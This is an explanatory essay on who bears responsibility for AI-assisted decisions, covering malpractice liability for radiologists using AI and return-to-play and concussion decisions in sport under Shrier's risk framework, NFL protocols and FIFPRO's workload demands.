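In a 2025 experiment, Michael Bernstein and colleagues had 1,334 American adults read about a radiologist who missed either a brain bleed or a lung cancer. Participants read one of five versions, which differed in whether the radiologist had used AI, whether the AI had found the abnormality, and whether participants learned the AI's error rate. AZmed, a company that sells AI for radiology, reports that 50.0% of participants held the radiologist liable when the AI had also missed the brain bleed, compared with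 72.9% when the AI had found it. For the cancer, the figures were 63.5% and 78.7%.

If the participants were spread evenly, each group had only about 130 people for each disease, and the difference for the brain bleed could plausibly be anywhere from 11 to 34 percentage points. In Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025), Bernstein said that missing something the AI found could be worse for a radiologist than missing it without AI.

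Jurors see a misleading selection of cases. A radiologist who dismisses nine false alarms and one real one will be sued only over the real one. When participants in one version of the experiment learned that half of the AI's alarms were false, the share who held the radiologist liable for the missed bleed fell from 72.9% to 48.8%, roughly the level when the AI had missed it too. A hospital that knows its system's error rate therefore has both a legal and a medical reason to record it.

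These results suggest that doctors take a legal risk when they reject an AI system's advice and turn out to be wrong. Fear of being sued could make them accept wrong advice. Radiologists who expect a jury to punish them for every AI flag they dismiss may order scans and biopsies for patients who don't need them.

In a follow-up published in 2026, Bernstein's team tested whether the order of work affects how jurors judge a radiologist. Radiology Business' *Medical malpractice and AI* describes a mock trial with nearly 300 jurors, in which a radiologist missed a brain bleed and the patient suffered irreversible brain damage. When the radiologist had read the scan only once, with the AI's result, nearly 75% of jurors thought the radiologist had failed in the duty of care. The figure was 53% when the radiologist had read the scan alone first and then again with the AI.

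Jurors may see reading twice as a sign of care and independence, even though the radiologist made the same mistake both times. Double reading takes more time, and hospitals could adopt it to protect themselves in court without knowing whether it helps radiologists reject wrong AI advice. AJMC (2026) notes that the experiment can't predict real outcomes and didn't test double reading when the AI also misses the abnormality.

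Real jurors hear expert witnesses, receive instructions from a judge and argue with one another, and many malpractice cases settle before a jury hears them. The mock-jury experiments are therefore better evidence of people's first reactions than of how often doctors will lose. They also concern only the doctor's share of the blame. A patient may sue the hospital for choosing or installing a system badly, or the developer for a defective product, but American courts have settled little about how these claims apply to medical AI. The European Union's revised product liability law, which applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, expressly treats software as a product.

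### What professional bodies expect

At its June 2026 annual meeting, the AMA adopted policies on AI in clinical decision support and in insurance decisions. TechTarget reports that the policy on clinical support calls for physician oversight of AI that supports doctors' decisions without replacing them. The policy on insurance opposes replacing physician review of coverage decisions with autonomous or semi-autonomous AI. The Texas Medical Association's *AI Coverage Decisions Need Physician Review, New AMA Policies Assert* adds that tools should have auditable data to demonstrate their safety and efficacy and be subject to rules on liability and documentation.

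In 2019 the AMA adopted a policy that developers of autonomous clinical AI must accept liability for failures of their systems. The policy also holds that if an organisation requires doctors to use AI in a way that prevents them from reducing the risk, the organisation should bear the liability. The AMA represents physicians and has an interest in limiting their liability, but the second rule also addresses the problem of a reviewer without real power.

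The Federation of State Medical Boards, which represents the bodies that license American doctors, puts more emphasis on individual responsibility. In its 2024 guidance, it holds physicians responsible for how they use AI and respond to its recommendations, and expects them to be able to give reasons for following or rejecting that advice. This is close to the "action and reason" field in a decision record. In Britain, the General Medical Council also holds doctors responsible for the decisions they make with AI and expects them to work within their competence.

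These regulators emphasise the clinician partly because they have power over clinicians but not software companies or insurers. Their statements also cover club doctors but not coaches.

The World Medical Association, which brings together national medical associations, revised its statement on AI in October 2025. It calls for a "physician in the loop", meaning a licensed physician who keeps final authority over decisions about patients. It also expects developers and health institutions to help make AI safe and accountable.

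All four bodies want a doctor to exercise judgement, but they differ on what should happen when an employer makes that impractical. Under the AMA's principle, an insurer that required its doctors to approve denials in batches, without access to patients' files, would be liable itself. A medical board could still ask the doctor who signed the denials why they had agreed to work that way.

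## Return-to-play decisions after injury and concussion

A return-to-play decision determines whether an injured athlete may train or compete again. A model can estimate the chance of another injury, but somebody has to decide how large a chance is acceptable. Sports doctors have a framework that separates these two judgements. For concussion, some sports also have rules about who makes those judgements.

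### A hamstring injury in three steps

Doctors, coaches, agents and relatives often disagree about an injured athlete without making their reasons clear. One may think the muscle hasn't healed, while another thinks the match is worth the risk. *Strategic Assessment of Risk and Risk Tolerance (StARRT) framework for return-to-play decision-making* (Shrier, 2015) proposes considering such questions separately, in three steps. The first two are to estimate how much stress the injured tissue can absorb and how much the planned activity will put on it, which together give the risk. The third is to set the risk tolerance, the highest acceptable risk. The athlete should return only if the risk is below that level.

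Suppose a midfielder strained a hamstring three weeks ago and his club has a cup final on Saturday (this example is invented). First, the doctor presses on the muscle, checks whether stretching it hurts, and finds that it is 90% as strong as the hamstring in the other leg. A model could compare these results with those of earlier players.

The second step depends on what he will do on Saturday. Tracker data help here because they show how far and how often he usually sprints. Shrier also includes general fitness in this step, since a tired player transfers more stress to other parts of the body. Fear of another injury also belongs here because it can change how someone plays. A model might then estimate the risk of each plan.

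| Plan for Saturday | Estimated risk of reinjury | If the tolerance is 10% | If the tolerance is 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full match | 18% | Don't play | Play |
| Last 20 minutes | 8% | Play | Play |
| Training without sprints | 2% | Train | Train |

Whether 10% or 20% is the right tolerance for reinjury risk depends on how much the final matters to the player compared with the harm of another injury. The scan and the tracker data don't show which is right. Shrier describes an athlete whose knee has a 15% risk of reinjury in competition. A clinician who normally accepts 10% might accept 20% if missing the Olympics could make the athlete depressed, but might not raise the limit for a 14-year-old who plays school basketball.

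Shrier considers a return-to-play decision inappropriate if the risk tolerance behind it depends on things unrelated to the athlete's well-being. The decision can therefore take into account a bonus the player would earn, but not the club's prize money. The player's interests and the club's are hard to separate in practice, because a club that wins a final may reward the player with a longer contract.

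A dashboard that shows only green or red has a risk tolerance built in, because someone chose the risk at which the colour changes. A doctor who sees green can't tell whether that threshold is 10% or 20%. A percentage for each plan would be more useful. The Barcelona model's advice on rest separates the forecast from the value judgement better than a colour does, but it weighs match-days the team would gain or lose and leaves out the player's health after he retires.

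The evidence that models can predict injuries is weak, and their training data cause a further problem in the first two steps. A return-to-play model learns from players whom doctors had already judged ready. If those who returned with 90% strength did well, that may be because doctors had held back others with the same strength who moved badly in training. The model could then underestimate the risk for a player the doctor has doubts about, much as the pneumonia models underestimated the risk for patients with asthma.

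Reinjury is also only one of the possible harms. In Shrier's hypothetical knee case, the clinician accepts a reinjury risk of under 10% and a 50% to 70% risk of pain, but not a 20% to 30% risk of being temporarily unable to work. The athlete doesn't return, because the decision follows the most restrictive of these judgments. A model that predicted only reinjury would have supported a return to play.

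Checking each harm separately can still miss a high combined risk. If three independent harms each have a 9% risk and the clinician accepts up to 10% for each, the athlete passes every check but has about a 25% chance of suffering at least one of them. The clinician would also need to set a limit on the risk of suffering at least one of the three.

### Who decides

Shrier leaves open who should make the decision, writing that a clinician, an athlete, a judge or several people together could use his framework. Each person at the club knows something the others don't, and each has incentives that could bias their judgment.

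| Person | Best placed to judge | Reason to bring him back too soon | Reason to hold him back too long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor | The state of the muscle | Works for the club | Fears blame for a second injury |
| Coach | What he will have to do in the match | Needs to win on Saturday | Wants him fit for later matches |
| Club's owner | What his absence costs the club | Wants the prize money | Wants to protect his transfer value |
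| Player | His pain, and what the final means to him | Could lose his place or a bonus | Fears another injury |

The risk estimate depends on how long the coach says he will play the midfielder. If he promises only 20 minutes, the estimate is 8%. But if a teammate gets hurt early, the coach may play the midfielder for an hour. A doctor who doubts the promise should assess the risk of a longer appearance.

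There is some evidence that clinicians already think in these three steps. *Validating the three step return to play decision model* (Shrier, 2014) reports an online survey that varied the details of written cases and asked clinicians whether they would let the athlete play. In one case, a college American football player had injured his shoulder joint. More clinicians allowed a full return when he was a kicker, who rarely gets hit, than when he was a linebacker, who collides with others at high speed. Many also became more willing to clear the linebacker when a team was considering him for a multimillion-dollar bonus, although his risk of reinjury hadn't changed. In another case, a knee brace greatly affected decisions about a hockey player with a moderate injury but had little effect when the injury was severe, presumably because the brace reduced the risk but not to a level the clinicians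 would accept.

The survey supports the framework as a description of how clinicians decide, but it can't show whether their decisions kept athletes healthy. It also shows how strongly money can influence those decisions. Unlike a club doctor, the clinicians in the survey had no employer waiting for an answer.

A club doctor has the same professional duties to a player as to any other patient, including consent and confidentiality. The World Medical Association's position that a physician should keep final authority over AI-assisted decisions about patients therefore applies in a football club too, even if the club bought the software and the coach likes its output.

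The player can refuse to play whatever the doctor decides or the model predicts, but his willingness to play doesn't oblige the doctor to declare him fit. His agreement means little if he doesn't know the risk. A doctor who has seen a risk estimate of 18% and tells the player only that he is "good to go" has left out what he most needs to know, along with any doubts about the estimate.

### Concussion as the strictest case

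A concussion is a brain injury caused by a blow to the head, neck or body. Standard scans don't show it, symptoms can take hours to develop, and the athlete may be too confused to weigh the risk of playing on. This makes the first of Shrier's steps unusually difficult on the day of a match.

*Consensus statement on concussion in sport* (Patricios, Schneider and colleagues, 2023) sets out the current guidance, which international experts agreed in Amsterdam in 2022. They intend to update it before the end of 2027 and state that it isn't a legal standard of care. Under the guidance, a player should leave the field if anyone suspects a concussion, whether from symptoms or from signs that teammates, medical staff or officials notice on the pitch or on video. The player should leave immediately if they show certain signs, including a seizure, confusion, poor balance or suspected loss of consciousness.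 They should not return that day unless an experienced health professional examines them and finds another cause, such as a leg injury that explains the poor balance.

This rule effectively fixes the risk tolerance before the match starts, so nobody can decide to accept more risk just because the match is a final. Shrier argues that the planned activity still matters after a concussion. If a basketball player gets headaches from five minutes of reading on the fifth day after the injury, most guidelines would keep that player out because another blow could cause death or lasting brain damage. A table tennis player with the same symptoms might recover more slowly by playing, but wouldn't face a higher risk of death during the game.

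Patricios and colleagues report that concussion laws and protocols are associated with fewer repeat concussions. These measures typically combine mandatory removal from play, clearance by a health professional, and education for coaches, parents and athletes, so it is hard to tell which part helps most.

The National Football League (NFL), the top American football league, and its players' union, the NFLPA, have agreed on a more detailed procedure. According to the NFL, several people can start a check, but very few can clear the player to return.

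| Decision | Who can make it | Coach's role |
|---|---|---|
| Start a concussion check | Medical staff, independent doctors, a spotter in the stadium, officials, teammates or the coach | Can start one |
| Let the player return to the same game | Club physician, once the player has completed every step of the checklist | None |
| Clear a player with a diagnosed concussion | Club physician, with confirmation from an independent doctor | None |

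A coach can't overrule a decision to keep a player out. Under the NFL and NFLPA's *NFL Collective Bargaining Agreement*, club employees face discipline if they knowingly skip a mandatory step.

Under the July 2020 version of the NFL's protocol, a player diagnosed with a concussion works through five phases, from light activity to full contact practice. There is no set timetable, and a player whose symptoms return goes back a phase. Before contact training, his results on tests of memory and thinking normally have to match those from before the injury. The club physician then clears him, but a doctor with no ties to any team must also examine him and agree. That doctor receives the test results, the reports from the game and any video of the injury. This second check is much closer to real human review than the signatures of Cigna's medical directors, who reportedly signed denials without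 seeing patients' records.

In October 2025, the NFL fined New York Giants head coach Brian Daboll and a running back for entering the medical tent and speaking to quarterback Jaxson Dart during his concussion check. *NFL-NFLPA Investigate, Find Giants and Other Relevant Parties ‘Properly Followed’ Concussion Protocols* (Hackney, 2025) reports fines of $200,000 for the club, $100,000 for Daboll and $15,000 for the running back. Daboll said he wanted to know how long the check would take because he was thinking of calling a timeout.

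The league and the union found that the visit had no effect on the examination. But influence is hard to detect, and a doctor might hurry without noticing. The rule works because it bans coaches from the tent whether or not they try to influence anyone, and an investigator can check the video to see who went in. California's AB 1979 protects a clinician's "ability" to exercise judgement, which is much harder for an inspector to observe.

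### Where AI could fit in a concussion protocol

Software could be used in this procedure to watch match video for possible head injuries or to test the player on the sideline. Watching video seems safer, provided the software can only start a check. A false alarm would waste a few minutes, and a doctor would still examine the player. The main danger would be missed injuries, since human spotters might watch less carefully if they expected the software to flag every blow.

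Human spotters are a useful comparison, but their accuracy is hard to measure. Front Office Sports reports that the NFL diagnosed 18% more concussions than in the 2021 regular season, which one person it interviewed attributed to better detection. The increase could also mean that more players got hurt. For football, experts published the *Football-Specific On-Pitch Concussion Assessment Protocol* (2026) in July, but its diagnostic accuracy still needs testing. Until researchers know how many concussions doctors miss with such a protocol, they can't show that adding AI reduces that number.

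Software that helped clear a player would need much stronger evidence. Patricios and colleagues advise against using computerised tests of memory and thinking on their own to diagnose or manage a concussion. They also describe "emerging technologies" as valuable for research but not yet suitable for routine care. A normal result from a sideline AI test would be most dangerous if a coach used it to argue for overriding a doctor's suspicion.

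### Who is accountable for AI advice in sport

The International Olympic Committee (IOC) says in its *Olympic AI Agenda* that it expects AI to help prevent injuries and tailor athletes' recovery plans. The agenda's five guiding principles cover integrity, fair access, memorable experiences for fans, respect for tradition alongside innovation, and collaboration. They are too general to help a club doctor decide what to do with a risk score.

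The agenda's separate list of conditions for trustworthy AI is more useful. It calls for documented policies that make clear who is accountable for AI outcomes, and for telling each user how their data are collected and how the AI's output may affect them. If the "user" of an injury model is the coach, this wording doesn't call for telling the player, who is the person affected. The agenda also doesn't provide for a doctor to review a recovery plan or for an athlete to challenge one. The IOC acknowledges that it doesn't govern all uses of AI in sport and promises to develop a framework.

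In its annual workload report of 3 December 2026, FIFPRO, the international footballers' union, found a broader lack of accountability. Flashscore's *FIFPRO* (2026) explains that clubs and national teams share players, but neither is responsible for a player's combined workload. Morocco's Achraf Hakimi spent 107 days of the 2025–26 season on international duty. FIFPRO also says that football is the only high-risk industry with no minimum standards for working time, health and safety, and no common way to measure workload and risk. The union makes this claim in support of its demands, and it would be difficult to verify against every other high-risk industry. The problem of two employers is more concrete and directly affects injury forecasts. If a club's records leave out what a player did with his national team, nobody at either organisation may be responsible for adding the missing data.

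FIFPRO blames the structure of the sport, not individual clubs or coaches. It wants clubs and national teams to share workload monitoring (Gallagher, 2026, *FIFPRO demands binding player rest protections*). It also wants players to have 14 consecutive days each year without training, monitoring or contact from their employers, because tracking and remote training programmes now extend into the off-season. The first demand would give employers more data, while the second would give them less. Both can be met if the shared records cover only working periods and injury models treat the break as missing data, not as a sign of low fitness.

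FIFPRO wants player unions, clubs and leagues to negotiate these protections. It also wants an independent body to monitor any working-time exceptions made for football, as Mynavi News' *「選手の休息と回復の権利が侵害」酷使される選手たち…FIFProがオフシーズンの“遠隔監視”や過密日程に警鐘* (2026) reports. An agreement on workload data could also cover the scores that clubs calculate from that data. In Europe, the unions can cite the European Commission's November 2026 strategy for sport, which treats players as workers, according to Gallagher's *FIFPRO welcomes EU recognition of players’ employment rights* (2026).

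### Should athletes see their own risk scores?

A player who can see his score and the data behind it can correct mistakes, such as a missing week of training with his national team. He may spot these errors before his club or national team does, because only he was present for all of his training. Access also makes contract negotiations fairer, since a player can't dispute a figure he doesn't know.

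Seeing the score could make a player anxious. Even an alert that is wrong six times out of seven could make him hold back in tackles or keep checking his hamstring. Shrier counts fear among the things that can change how an athlete plays, so showing the score might change the risk it is meant to measure. This is a reason for the doctor to explain the score and its error rate in person, and to let the player choose not to see it, but it is a weak reason to hide the score from a player who asks, particularly if his coach can already see it.

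Deselection is a more serious worry. If the coach drops players with high scores, players will learn to keep their scores low. The midfielder might report eight hours of sleep after a bad night, or stay quiet about a tight muscle. The doctor and the model would then have worse information. A club could reduce this incentive by keeping the score with the medical staff and telling the coach only what the player can safely do, such as play for 20 minutes. It could also agree not to use the score in contract talks. Giving players a copy creates a smaller risk, which is that an agent or a prospective club could press them to hand it over. An agreement would need to stop other clubs from asking for it.

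A right to contest the score should cover more than the input data. The midfielder may accept every number in his record and still think that the model doesn't apply well to him, or that the doctor has set the wrong limit on acceptable risk for a final. Under the NFL's concussion protocol, the league and the players' union jointly approve the independent doctor who confirms each clearance. A football league and its players' union could appoint doctors in the same way to review disputed scores. The reviewer would examine the player before seeing the model's estimate, then give separate answers on how risky the match is and whether that risk is acceptable for him.
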